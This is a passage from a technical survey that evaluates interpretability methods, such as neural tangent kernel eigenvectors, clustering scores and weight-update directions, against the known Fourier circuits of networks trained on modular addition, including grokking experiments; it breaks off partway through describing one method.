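For example, suppose three skills have four samples each. A method splits the first skill into two clusters of two and merges the other two into a cluster of eight. There are T = 66 pairs, with A = 18, B = 30 and O = 14. E is then 8.18, and the index is 5.82/15.82 = 0.37.

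| Clustering of the 12 samples | Homogeneity | Completeness | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First skill split, others correct | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Second and third skills merged, first correct | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| One skill split, two merged | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Every sample in its own cluster | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| All samples in one cluster | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last two rows show why a researcher should not report homogeneity or completeness alone. Random clusterings also become more homogeneous as the number of clusters grows, so a fair comparison keeps that number fixed. The adjusted Rand index corrects for random grouping, so random clusterings score zero on average, but it does not correct for grouping by something visible in the input, such as the control bits in sparse parity.

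Kangaslahti and colleagues use "homogeneity" for a different quantity, better called best purity. They look for clusters of additions that involve carrying a digit, and report the share of carries in the purest cluster. Because this is a maximum over many clusters, the value expected by chance depends on cluster size. If half of all samples involve a carry, a random cluster of 5 has a 1 in 32 chance of containing only carries, and a random cluster of 10 has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Among 40 random clusters, the chance that at least one contains only carries is 72% for clusters of 5 and about 4% for clusters of 10.

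Kangaslahti and colleagues set a minimum cluster size of 150. A random cluster of that size would be more than 65% carries by chance less than once in a thousand times. But when they replaced the method's chosen weight directions with random ones, the best purity fell only from 0.973 to 0.902, so beating random grouping doesn't show that the chosen directions matter.

### Reconstruction and participation ratio

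Honarvar scores trajectory modes by how well a few of them reproduce the network's outputs. If s lists the true outputs or output changes, s̄ is their mean and ŝ is the reconstruction from the retained modes, then

R² = 1 − Σ(ŝᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)².

A perfect reconstruction has an R² of 1, a constant guess at the mean has an R² of 0, and anything worse than that guess has a negative R². Because R² depends on the total squared error across all outputs, it can be high even when the reconstruction picks the wrong answer. Suppose a network gives five candidate answers the scores 3.0, 2.9, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.9. A reconstruction that swaps the first two has an R² of 0.9993 but picks the wrong answer. Similarly, in Honarvar's language model experiment, a reconstruction with an R² of 0.967 never matched the trained model's top prediction.

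R² also depends only on the subspace that the retained modes span. Mixing these modes with each other leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a high R² cannot show that each mode is a separate unit of learning.

Zero is a lenient baseline for R², because a prediction only has to beat a constant to exceed it. Honarvar adds two stricter controls. One uses random subspaces of the same dimension as the modes' subspace. A random K-dimensional subspace of a P-dimensional weight space captures, on average, K/P of the squared length of a weight change. The other control shuffles the weights within each mode and flips some signs, in the same way for every mode. This preserves the modes' lengths and the angles between them but changes which weights move together.

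The participation ratio measures how many modes share the work. Honarvar takes each mode's contribution to the output change, squares it and sums over outputs to get an energy, and divides by the total to get a share ρ_k. The ratio is

PR = 1 / Σ ρ_k².

Four equal shares give 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9, although it takes three modes to reach 90% of the energy. Honarvar also reports the number of modes needed to reach 90%.

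The participation ratio does not account for cancellation between modes. If three modes change an output by +10, −10 and +1, the ratio is 2.0, which suggests that the first two account for nearly all of the change, but they cancel and the third equals the entire net change. The ratio also depends on the chosen basis, because any single weight change lies along one direction, and a basis that includes this direction gives a ratio of exactly 1. A small ratio therefore describes a particular set of modes, not the number of skills a network is learning.

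Chance alone can make the ratio much smaller than the number of modes. If 50 modes contributed independent, normally distributed amounts to a single output, the ratio would be about 17. A common check for principal components compares their eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size. This check is too easy to pass for checkpoints, because each checkpoint starts from the previous one, and even a random walk produces a few dominant components.

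### Recall, precision and interventions

Recall is the share of the known mechanism that a method finds, and precision is the share of the method's output that belongs to the mechanism. The main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five of 56 frequencies. A method that lists ten frequencies, including four of the five, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 40%. Ten frequencies chosen at random would include 0.9 of the five on average. Listing all 56 would give a recall of 100% but a precision of 9%.

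Subspace overlap gives both recall (S/m) and precision (S/k). A block of 56 eigenvectors that contains all 28 waves in a therefore has perfect recall for them but only 50% precision. If the other half consists of waves in b, which the network also uses, the precision for the two families together is 100%. The scores depend on what the researcher counts as the mechanism, so they should decide this before looking at the modes. For clusters, precision is the same as purity. Kangaslahti and colleagues' purest cluster is 97.3% pure but contains only 73.6% of the relevant carries.

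These correlational scores measure how closely a mode resembles a mechanism, but a mode can resemble a mechanism without having any role in learning it. Lin states this limit for the kernel eigenvectors. An interventional test changes something about the mode and observes the effect. For example, Honarvar restarts training from the same initial weights and removes the part of every gradient along the leading modes, so the weights never move in those directions.

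Blocking any direction that looks important might slow training, so this test needs matched controls too. Honarvar separately blocks two controls: other modes that move the weights by a similar amount but affect outputs less, and shuffled copies of the leading modes. On an induction task, blocking the leading modes themselves reduced accuracy on new sequences much more than blocking either control. This is evidence that learning within the allotted training time depended on those directions. It doesn't identify what they compute, because blocking a direction that only makes all outputs larger could also reduce accuracy.

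Predicting which behaviors should change when a mode is blocked, and which should not, would connect the two kinds of test. If a mode represents frequency 14 in modular addition, blocking it should weaken that frequency in the outputs and leave the other four largely intact. Blocking an induction mode should mainly worsen predictions after repeated tokens.

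## Do eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel find the Fourier circuits of modular addition?

The eigenvectors largely find the Fourier circuits in the two small networks at the centre of Lin's tests, a feedforward network and a transformer, both trained on addition modulo 29. In each, the leading eigenvectors of the empirical neural tangent kernel span almost exactly the waves that the known algorithms use. The match is looser in transformers trained from other random seeds, and half of the structure in the feedforward network is present before training.

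### From gradients to a score for each input

For a network with several outputs, the kernel is

K_ij(x, x′) = Σ_μ ∂f_i(x)/∂w_μ · ∂f_j(x′)/∂w_μ,

where f_i is the i-th output and the sum runs over all weights w_μ. The two-weight network from the first section has one output, so each pair of inputs gets one number. A network for addition modulo 29 has 841 inputs and 29 outputs, which makes 841² × 29², or about 595 million, numbers. Eigenvectors require a square table, and there are several ways to get one:

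- The per-class kernel keeps a single output (i = j) and has 841 rows and columns.
- The flattened kernel gives every combination of an input and an output its own row, so it has 24,389 rows and columns.
- A layerwise kernel restricts the sum to the weights of one layer. It can be per-class or flattened, and the layerwise kernels add up to the full kernel.

An eigenvector of a per-class kernel has one entry per input, and this entry is the input's score. To score an input x outside the dataset, Lin multiplies each entry u_n by the kernel value between x and the n-th input, then adds up the products:

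s(x) = Σ_n u_n K(x_n, x).

For an input in the dataset, this returns its eigenvector entry times the eigenvalue. In the two-weight example, the leading eigenvector (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives a new input (x₁, x₂) the score 0.71(2x₁ + x₂) + 0.71(2x₁ − x₂), or about 2.83x₁, which does not depend on x₂.

A flattened eigenvector has one entry for each output on each input. To get one score per input, a researcher can arrange these entries in a table and keep the leading component of its singular value decomposition, as Lin does for the language model Gemma-3-270M.

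### Why the method rests on a conjecture

Kernel theory starts from one step of gradient descent. With a squared-error loss and step size η, the step changes the output on x by approximately

−η Σ_n K(x, x_n)(f(x_n) − y_n),

where y_n is the target for training input x_n. The approximation drops all terms that are quadratic or higher in the weight changes. If these terms stay negligible throughout training, the kernel stays constant and the steps form a geometric series. For a network whose outputs start at zero, the sum of the series is

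f(x) = Σ_n Σ_m K(x, x_n)(K⁻¹)_nm y_m,

which statisticians call kernel regression.

This formula is exact for the two-weight network because the network's output is linear in its weights. Suppose we train it only on A and B, with targets 3 and 1. Their kernel has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), and multiplying its inverse by the targets gives 0.75 and −0.25. The kernel entries between C and these two inputs are 1 and −1, so the predicted output on C is 1 × 0.75 + (−1) × (−0.25) = 1, which is the correct target for C.

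For nonlinear networks, the proof requires a network much wider than it is deep, with starting weights scaled down by the square root of the width. The kernel then hardly changes during training, and *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* makes the standard objection that a network with a fixed kernel does not learn features. Lin avoids this objection by computing the kernel at the end of training, when it reflects whatever the weights have learned. Earlier work described by Canatar and Pehlevan (2022) gives some support for this choice, since kernel regression reproduced a trained network's output when it used the final kernel but not when it used the initial one.

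Even a perfect match of this kind would not show that individual eigenvectors are features, because kernel regression uses all the eigenvectors together and any invertible kernel reproduces its own training targets. Modular addition is a good place to test the separate assumption that the eigenvectors of a kernel that predicts well correspond to features, because its features are known.

### Two blocks of 56 eigenvectors in a feedforward network

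Lin's first network follows Gromov's set-up, with 512 hidden neurons, and trains on 70% of the pairs. Its test accuracy jumps between epochs 75 and 100.

After training, the sorted eigenvalues drop sharply at two points, marking off two blocks of 56 eigenvectors, each just large enough for two families of 28 waves. The first block has an overlap of 27.54 out of 28 with the waves in a, and it also contains the waves in b. The second has an overlap of 26.53 out of 28 with the waves in a + b (the sum waves), and it also contains the waves in a − b (the difference waves). The second block is better evidence of learning, because the first block's content comes from the form of the kernel and is already present at initialisation.

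Lin leaves open why the kernel recovers these waves, but Gromov's formula for the weights explains the second block. With θ = 2πk/p, a neuron of frequency k computes

(cos(θa + φ₁) + cos(θb + φ₂))² = 1 + ½cos(2θa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2θb + 2φ₂) + cos(θ(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(θ(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

The part of the kernel that comes from the output weights is the inner product of these squared activities on two inputs. With many neurons and random phases, the different kinds of wave don't mix, and each has an eigenvalue proportional to its squared amplitude. The sum and difference waves have amplitude 1 and the other two kinds have amplitude ½, so the sum and difference waves have equal eigenvalues, four times as large as those of the other two. If all 14 frequencies are equally common, this produces a block of 28 + 28 = 56 directions, as observed.

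The same formula gives the difference waves, which cancel before they reach the output, the same eigenvalue as the sum waves, which carry the answer. The block's eigenvectors therefore capture what the hidden neurons compute, but its eigenvalues don't distinguish the half that the network uses from the half that it doesn't.

### Separating the individual waves

Because the eigenvalues within a block are nearly equal, its single eigenvectors are mixtures of many waves. An earlier version of Lin's paper separates the waves by their smoothness:

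1. Define the roughness of a pattern v in the a direction as the sum of (v(a, b) − v(a + 1, b))² over all inputs, with the last value of a wrapping round to the first.
2. Within the first block, find directions at right angles to each other, ordered from smoothest to roughest. Waves in b have zero roughness in the a direction, so they come first.
3. Take the smoothest 28 directions and order them again, this time by roughness in the b direction.

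A wave in b with frequency k and unit norm has a roughness of 4 sin²(πk/29) in the b direction. The roughness rises from 0.05 at frequency 1 to 3.99 at frequency 14, so the procedure sorts the waves by frequency. In the first block, its directions matched the Fourier modes one to one.

For the second block, Lin measured roughness along the two diagonals of the grid. A step along one diagonal changes a + b by two, so the sum waves of frequencies 1 and 14 are almost as smooth along that diagonal as patterns that don't change along it. These waves mixed with some of the difference waves, so the separation was only approximate.

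The procedure assumes that the inputs lie on a circle, though it doesn't require the frequencies in advance. Sorting functions on a circle by smoothness produces sines and cosines, so the procedure would find single waves in any block that contained complete families. The one-to-one match therefore adds little to the evidence from the block overlap.

Lin also asked whether somebody who didn't already know the answer could recognise a mode. Starting from a random input, gradient ascent changed the input's 58 numbers to raise the score s(x) for one of the separated directions. For a direction of frequency k in b, this produced an input with k peaks across the positions that encode b, so a researcher could plausibly find the frequency by counting peaks. But the smoothness procedure had already separated these directions, and they came from the first block, which doesn't depend on training.

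### What changes during grokking

The second block's overlap with the sum waves is small at initialisation. It rises smoothly until around the end of the jump in test accuracy, and its slope has a local maximum near the start of the jump. The transformer shows the same pattern. Its test accuracy begins to rise around epoch 200, which is about when the overlap between the sum waves and the five leading eigenvectors of its final layer grows fastest.

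The smooth rise is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the Fourier circuit in their transformer formed well before test accuracy jumped. Lin suggests that such curves could help monitor when a network acquires a feature. However, any curve that rises from near zero to near its maximum has to be steepest somewhere, so only the timing of the steepest part is informative.

In the earlier version, Lin observes that the eigenvectors begin to align well before the transition and continue afterwards, with no special change at the transition itself. The eigenvalues of the second block, however, jump, so the second cliff appears at the same time as grokking. This difference matters for monitoring. A researcher can calculate the overlap only if they already know which waves to look for, but they can see a new cliff in the sorted eigenvalues without that knowledge.

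The cliffs also appear with other moduli. Lin trained networks with p = 19, 23 and 31, on 80%, 75% and 65% of the pairs. For these moduli, two families of waves should have 36, 44 and 60 directions, and the cliffs had these sizes in every case. There was one cliff before grokking and two after. In these checks, Lin counted the directions but did not measure which waves they contain.

### Layer by layer in a transformer

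The transformer has one layer, four attention heads and 256 hidden neurons, and it trains on half the pairs. In the run Lin analyses most closely, the transformer uses only frequencies 1 and 12.

The full kernel is of little use here because the network has no layer normalisation, a step that rescales internal activity to a standard size. As a result, the eigenvalues of the layerwise kernels differ by orders of magnitude. The full kernel is the sum of the layerwise kernels, so the layer with the largest gradients dominates it. If one layer had eigenvalues around 1,000 and another around 1, even the second layer's strongest mode would rank far down among the full kernel's eigenvectors. Lin therefore computes a separate kernel for each group of weights.

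The table compares the eigenvectors with two families of waves. The symmetric input waves are cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), and the sum waves are cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), where w = 2πk/29. With two frequencies, each family has four directions, so a perfect overlap is 4.

| Weights | Eigenvectors | Symmetric input waves | Sum waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (values and outputs) | 1–5 | 3.86 | 0.12 |
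| Into the hidden neurons | 1–5 | 3.89 | 0.05 |
| Out of the hidden neurons | 1–5 | 3.90 | 0.02 |
| Out of the hidden neurons | 6–9 | 0.02 | 3.94 |
| Unembedding (final layer) | 1–5 | 0.02 | 3.97 |
| Unembedding (final layer) | 6–9 | 3.92 | 0.00 |

Overlaps with difference waves are at most 0.04. The leading blocks have five eigenvectors instead of four, which Lin suggests is because they also contain a constant pattern. The early weights show waves in the separate inputs, the hidden neurons show both families, and waves in a + b come first at the output. This order agrees with the known mechanism.

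Lin's formulas for the layerwise kernels explain these results. Each output of the network is the final internal activity multiplied by that output's unembedding weights. The gradient with respect to those weights is therefore the activity, and the unembedding kernel is the inner product of the final activity on two inputs. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of the activity, calculated without subtracting the mean. The constant pattern appears because the mean isn't subtracted. The kernel for the weights that leave the hidden neurons is likewise the inner product of the neurons' activity on two inputs, times a factor that doesn't depend on the inputs.

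So a researcher could have obtained four of the six rows from the network's activity alone, without computing any gradients. At these layers, the functional and representation-level descriptions are the same. The kernel adds information only at the earlier weights, where it also reflects how later layers use the activity. For the weights into the hidden neurons, for example, the kernel multiplies the inner product by a factor that depends on which neurons respond to both inputs.

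The row for those weights is also relevant to the dispute about clock and pizza networks. Half of each symmetric input wave is a coordinate of the averaged point that a pizza network uses. A clock network should already have sum waves at this stage, but the five leading eigenvectors contain almost none. This fits Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' finding that the neurons receive averaged points even in networks with ordinary attention. It does not settle the dispute, because Lin reports only the first five eigenvectors for these weights, and sum waves could appear in later ones.

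### Other random seeds

Lin repeated the transformer experiment with four more seeds, each trained for 4,000 epochs. The next table gives each block's overlap with the family it matched in the main run, as a percentage of the maximum. Where there are two figures, they are for the first and second blocks.

| Run | Frequencies used | Test accuracy | Attention | Into neurons | Out of neurons | Unembedding |
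|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96.9% | 83% | 92% | 91%, 54% | 80%, 86% |
| 2 | 4 | 67.0% | 63% | 68% | 67%, 43% | 55%, 54% |
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 93% | 96% | 73%, 68% | 99%, 99% |
| 4 | 3 | 91.9% | 78% | 77% | 62%, 38% | 71%, 60% |

Lin describes the pattern as robust across runs, which is fair for the kind of wave that dominates each block, but the size of the overlap varies a lot. Runs with higher test accuracy have higher average overlap, with run 3 highest, followed by runs 1, 4 and 2. The number of frequencies does not explain this order, since run 1 uses more frequencies than run 4 but has higher overlaps. The most likely explanation is that some networks had not finished learning the circuit, and Lin also suspects that training stopped too early.

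Some of the overlaps are low more because of the order of the eigenvectors than because the eigenvectors miss the waves. In run 3, the first block for the weights out of the neurons has an overlap of 2.92 with the symmetric input waves and 1.00 with the sum waves. The second block has overlaps of 0.98 and 2.70. About one direction of each kind is in the other kind's block, but together the two blocks contain 3.90 of the 4 symmetric input directions and 3.70 of the 4 sum directions. In run 1, by contrast, difference waves take up part of the second block, with an overlap of 2.43, and the two blocks together contain only 4.45 of the 8 sum directions.

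Most of these runs had no sharp cliffs in their eigenvalues, so Lin used the known number of frequencies to decide how many eigenvectors to include in each block. Someone analysing a network with an unknown mechanism would not know that number.

### The toy model of superposition

Earlier versions of the paper include a test on a network whose features are planted in the data. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. The toy model receives 50 numbers, each of which is one feature, compresses them into a smaller hidden layer and tries to restore them:

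f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

A sparsity setting determines how often features are zero. Many features are active at once in the dense regime, but few are in the sparse regime, so overlapping directions do less harm there and the network can store more features. The features also differ in importance, because the loss weights the error on each feature 0.8 times as much as the error on the one before it. The last feature therefore counts about 1/56,000 as much as the first.

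Lin used the flattened kernel and varied the sparsity and the size of the hidden layer. The eigenvalues had two cliffs. The position of the first tracked the number of features the network could restore, and that of the second tracked the total number of features. In both regimes, the leading eigenvectors aligned with individual features.

A simplified case shows why this can happen. Suppose that the biases are zero, only one feature is active at a time, and the network represents the features it stores as orthogonal unit vectors. If the same stored feature has the value s in one input and t in another, the four terms of the kernel for its output all equal st, so the kernel is 4st. The kernel is zero for two inputs with different active features. Each stored feature therefore contributes exactly one eigenvector, whose entries are proportional to the feature's values. The number of nonzero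 eigenvalues equals the number of stored features, as at the first cliff.

The alignment depended on an adjustment for importance. Lin multiplied the gradients of output i by 0.8^(βi/2) before computing the kernel. The loss function implies β = 1, because weighting a squared error by 0.8^i is the same as multiplying the output and its target by 0.8^(i/2). But Lin tried several values, and the displayed match between eigenvectors and features uses β = 0.3. Relative to the first output, β = 0.3 shrinks the gradients of the last one to 19% of their size, whereas β = 1 would shrink them to 0.4%. A researcher can see which setting gives the clearest match only if the features are already known.

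This test is also easier than modular addition in that its features are the input numbers themselves. In modular addition, the network has to compute the waves in a + b from one-hot inputs.

### Would removing an eigenvector change the network's behaviour?

Lin acknowledges that none of these experiments changes a network along an eigenvector and measures the effect. The outputs depend nonlinearly on the attention weights and the weights into the hidden neurons, so only an experiment could show what such a change to those weights would do.

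The outputs are linear in the final activity, so removing an unembedding eigenvector's pattern from that activity removes the same pattern from every output. If the pattern is a sum wave, this resembles Nanda and colleagues' deletion of a single frequency from the outputs, which sharply raised the loss. The first block of unembedding eigenvectors has an overlap of 3.97 with the sum waves, so removing it should seriously harm the model's performance.

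Removing the second block, by contrast, should do little harm. It matches the symmetric input waves almost as well, with an overlap of 3.92, but the known algorithm doesn't use these waves in its final scores. Removing it might even help, since Nanda and colleagues' network improved when they kept only the sum waves in its outputs.

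## Which kernel results would appear without a learned circuit?

In Lin's feedforward network, the first block of 56 eigenvectors matches the waves in a and in b before training. The second block needs training, but its match with the waves in a + b has a simpler explanation than a circuit, because a + b is also the label. Kernel machines without neurons can also learn modular addition and develop Fourier structure.

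### The first cliff before training

In this network, the input weights contribute the following term to the kernel for output i:

4 (x · x′) Σ_k V_ik² h_k(x) h_k(x′).

Here h_k(x) is the input to hidden neuron k before squaring, and V_ik is the weight from that neuron to output i. Lin traces the first cliff to the factor x · x′, which doesn't depend on the weights. Each input consists of two one-hot vectors, so x · x′ is 2 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share only a or only b, and 0 for all others.

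With random starting weights, h_k(x) and h_k(x′) are correlated only through the weights they share, so the sum over neurons also averages to a multiple of x · x′. The whole term is therefore proportional to (x · x′)², which is 4, 1 or 0. If the weights are normally distributed, the output weights contribute a constant plus another multiple of (x · x′)².

These values don't change if we add 1 to a in both pairs, modulo p. A table with this symmetry is circulant, meaning each row is the previous row shifted one place, with the last entry wrapping round. Multiplying a wave by a circulant table adds up shifted copies of the wave, which gives a wave of the same frequency. So Fourier waves are eigenvectors of every circulant table, whatever its entries.

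For p = 29, the eigenvalues of (x · x′)² on the full grid of 841 pairs are as follows.

| Pattern over the pairs | Directions | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 60 |
| Depends only on a, mean zero | 28 | 31 |
| Depends only on b, mean zero | 28 | 31 |
| Everything else, including all sum and difference waves | 784 | 2 |

The drop from 31 to 2 is the first cliff. A real network, with a limited number of neurons, only approximates these averages, but the gap is large enough to remain despite some noise. The calculation doesn't use the targets, so a network about to learn multiplication or a table of random answers would start with the same cliff.

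Training hardly affects this part of the kernel. If we insert Gromov's formula for the trained weights, with all frequencies equally common, the input weights contribute a multiple of (x · x′)(x · x′ − 2/p). The eigenvalue for functions of a is then 29 instead of 31, and the lowest eigenvalue is still 2. We therefore can't use the first block to distinguish a network that has learned the Fourier algorithm from one that has learned nothing.

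### What a perfect overlap with a complete family means

The first block contains every function of a with mean zero, not just waves. A function of a has 29 values, and requiring a mean of zero leaves 28 dimensions. The 14 cosines and 14 sines are orthogonal, so they span the entire space. This weighs against Lin's suggestion that the kernel at initialisation could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features.

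The same happens with p = 3, where the only cosine is (1, −0.5, −0.5) and the only sine is (0, 0.87, −0.87). The pattern (1, −1, 0), which contrasts a = 0 with a = 1, equals the cosine minus 0.58 times the sine. Every pattern with mean zero is a combination of these two waves. A perfect overlap with all the waves in a therefore shows that the block contains all functions of a alone. Polynomials in a, or contrasts between single values, would get the same score.

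The argument also applies to a + b. The 28 sum waves span every mean-zero function of the label, and kernels often come to resemble the labels during training. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) reports that the kernel became more similar to the class labels in networks trained on images of handwritten digits. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), larger learning rates made the leading eigenvectors of the final kernel align more closely with the targets.

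Memorisation alone could produce a high score. Suppose a kernel's leading patterns equal the sum waves on the 70% of pairs used for training and are zero on the rest. Each pattern keeps about 70% of its wave's squared length, so the overlap would be about 0.7 × 28 = 19.6, ten times the chance value. Lin's 26.53 is higher, which suggests that the kernel also groups unseen pairs by their sum. But the network's perfect test accuracy already implied that the network handles unseen pairs correctly.

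Individual eigenvectors can reveal more than the whole span if their eigenvalues differ. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 97. They took the kernel for each pair's correct output and averaged its entries by label to get a 97 × 97 table. The table's leading eigenvectors sharpened into waves between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although for much of that time the network had already fitted its training data.

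Averaging by label guarantees that every eigenvector is a function of the label, but it doesn't guarantee waves. In an untrained network, the averaged table has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, so no function of the label has a larger eigenvalue than any other. The waves are therefore a result of training. However, the averaged table can't show how important functions of the label are compared with the other patterns in the full kernel.

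### Stronger evidence

The difference waves in Lin's second block are better evidence for the mechanism than the sum waves. Knowing a − b doesn't help predict a + b, so alignment with the labels can't explain why the difference waves rise from the lowest eigenvalue to the second block. Gromov's squaring neurons explain this rise because each neuron has a single frequency. Products of a function of a and a function of b span 28 × 28 = 784 dimensions, but the sum and difference waves span only the 56 dimensions where both functions have the same frequency.

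Lin's transformer avoids the spanning problem because its frequencies are sparse. The main run uses two of the 14 frequencies, so its four sum waves span only a small part of the 28-dimensional space of label functions. Four random directions in that space would have an expected overlap of 4 × 4/28 = 0.57 with these waves. Even if we chose the best of the 91 possible pairs after seeing the directions, the overlap would be only about 1. The labels favour no frequency over another, so label alignment alone can't explain the observed overlap of 3.97.

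### Controls that would separate the explanations

An untrained network is the simplest control. A random block of 56 directions from the lowest 784 should have an overlap of 56 × 28/784 = 2 with the sum waves. This fits Lin's observation that the overlap starts small.

A scrambled addition table would be a sharper test. The researcher randomly renames the values of a and, separately, those of b, then trains the network on the sums of the hidden original numbers. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove for a closely related version of the task that gradient descent from random weights learns a scrambled table exactly as well as the ordinary one. The first block should still match the ordinary waves in a, since renaming doesn't change which patterns depend only on a. The second block should match waves in the hidden sum instead of the ordinary sum waves, and its overlap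 with the ordinary ones should drop to about 2.

If every pair gets a random label, there is no rule to learn, but the first block should still appear. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that the first layer's weights still align with the covariance of the inputs when the labels are random. For one-hot pairs, all 28 patterns over a have equal variance, so this alignment would not favour particular waves. Sparse frequencies in a network trained on random labels would therefore be surprising and would weaken the evidence from Lin's transformer.

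Comparing runs that generalise with runs that only fit the training data would show which structure accompanies generalisation. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) produced both kinds of run by changing only the weight decay. They trained networks on 80% of the pairs, with random labels on a tenth of the training examples. Without weight decay, the network fitted every training example but got 0% on the test pairs. With a small amount, it reached almost 100% on the test pairs.

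The overlap with sum waves might not fall to chance in the failed run, since He and colleagues find that weight decay removes noise from a Fourier representation that already exists. But the kernel should differ between memorisation and generalisation. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reports that the Jacobian of a small network for addition modulo 17 rotated substantially between these stages in a single run. Lin's experiments don't include scrambled tables, random labels or runs that never generalise, so these predictions remain untested for the kernel's eigenvectors.

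### What fixed kernels cannot learn

The symmetry that creates the first cliff also makes the untrained kernel useless for addition. Suppose we fit kernel regression with (x · x′)² to 840 of the 841 pairs, leaving out 3 + 5. The right answer, 8, gets a score of −0.03, and each of the 28 wrong answers gets 0.04. This happens because the kernel is nonzero only between 3 + 5 and training pairs that have 3 first or 5 second, and none of those pairs sum to 8.

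Mohamadi and colleagues prove a limit for methods that choose their kernel before seeing the data and whose kernel treats all numberings of the inputs alike. For some constant C, any such method trained on fewer than Cp² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. The idea of the proof is that the method must do equally well on every scrambled table, but with n training pairs its predictions are combinations of only n functions, too few to approximate all those tables.

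Networks that change their features need a smaller share of the grid as p grows. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, networks generalised after training on 2p^(5/3) pairs, which is 41% of the grid for p = 113 and 26% for p = 433. The kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically.

The theorem doesn't give a practical value for C. It also concerns squared error, so a kernel could in principle have a large error and still rank the right answers first. Finally, it doesn't apply to kernels computed from trained weights, such as Lin's end-of-training kernel, because those weights depend on the training labels.

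Results on other tasks suggest that the position of the labels in the kernel's spectrum matters more generally. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) used eigenvectors of the initial kernel as targets. On targets with smaller eigenvalues, a fixed-kernel model performed poorly, but a network that learned features could still reduce its test loss. In modular addition, every function of the label has the lowest eigenvalue at the start of training. By contrast, *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) finds that the labels of a standard set of small photographs align with the kernel and remain aligned throughout training.

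### Kernel machines that learn features

A kernel machine can overcome the limit if it adapts its kernel to the labels. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used an algorithm called a recursive feature machine. One version has the kernel (xᵀMx′)², where M is a table of weights for pairs of input entries, and repeats two steps:

1. Fit the training data exactly by kernel regression. At first M is the identity, so the kernel is (x · x′)², as in the untrained network.
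2. Compute the average gradient outer product. For each training input, take the gradient of every output with respect to the input entries (not the weights), multiply the gradient's entries in pairs, and add up the results over outputs. Average these tables over the training inputs, and use the square root of the resulting matrix as the new M.

The algorithm has no neurons and doesn't use gradient descent. With p = 61 and half the pairs used for training, its test accuracy stayed near zero for the first eight iterations and then rose sharply to 100%, while its training error was zero throughout. The part of M that links the entries for a with those for b gradually developed stripes of constant value along its wrapped diagonals or antidiagonals. Mallinar and colleagues call both patterns circulant, and found similar ones in neural networks trained on the same task.

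The exact entries of the circulant matrix hardly matter. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix, a standard fixed kernel learned modular addition and did better than the Recursive Feature Machine, which had to learn its own features. They also proved that kernel regression with certain hand-chosen circulant matrices is equivalent to the Fourier algorithm for modular subtraction when the training data include every input pair.

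Fourier structure can therefore appear in a kernel without a neural circuit, because it can come from the symmetry of the task. Wang and colleagues use this symmetry to derive the Fourier basis without looking at a trained network. For a fixed a, the table that pairs each b with its sum is a shift by a places, and all such shifts have the Fourier waves as eigenvectors. In a network with small starting weights, the main terms of the gradient then act on each frequency separately. The starting weights and weight decay only select among the waves determined by the task.

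### Structure without generalisation

Removing some pairs from the grid breaks the exact shift symmetry but leaves the first cliff. On a random 70% of the pairs, patterns that depend only on a would still have eigenvalues of about 0.7 × 29 + 2 = 22, compared with 2 for most other patterns.

Carefully chosen partial grids reveal more. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained recursive feature machines on all pairs modulo 61 except those of the form (a, a). Accuracy on the missing pairs was 0%. When they moved one random pair from the training set to the test set, the version with a Gaussian kernel reached 98% test accuracy. The version with the quadratic kernel above needed many more removals and reached 91% after 200.

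The full training set contains the mirror image (b, a) of every pair (a, b), and the machine learned only this exchange. The exchange maps (a, a) to itself, so it provides no information about the missing pairs. M still had clear stripes, one for the identity and one for the exchange. An ideal stripe is a circulant block with Fourier waves as eigenvectors, so a check that looked only for Fourier structure would pass a model that gets every test pair wrong.

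Tomàs and colleagues then tested whether the stripes drive the predictions. They trained new machines on a random half of the pairs modulo 29, starting with an M that already encoded the exchange. If the stripes drive the predictions, a machine should answer a test pair correctly only when its mirror image is in the training set. This was true for every test pair.

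## Do the main directions of weight updates match the structure of modular tasks?

The main directions of weight updates partly match the structure of modular addition and multiplication. When Xu pushed a trained transformer along the leading directions of recent weight change, the disturbance varied with the answer, and one Fourier mode stood out clearly from noise. For subtraction and for a² + b², the leading directions looked no more regular than lower-ranked ones. Xu did not identify the frequencies that the same networks use to compute, so the positive results do not yet establish a match with a known mechanism.

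### From weight changes to a map over inputs

Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, using half of the pairs for training. With weight decay, the networks grokked a + b, a − b, ab and a² + b², but never learned a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. Three seeds per operation, with and without weight decay, make 36 runs. The method has five steps:

1. Take 20 successive changes of the attention weights, each a list of 131,072 numbers.
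2. Compute their Gram matrix, the 20 × 20 table of inner products between the changes. Its eigenvalues measure how much of the movement lies along each of 20 directions at right angles to each other.
3. Find the largest ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues, giving more weight to ratios near the top of the list. This drop is the "spectral edge", and the directions above it are the leading ones.
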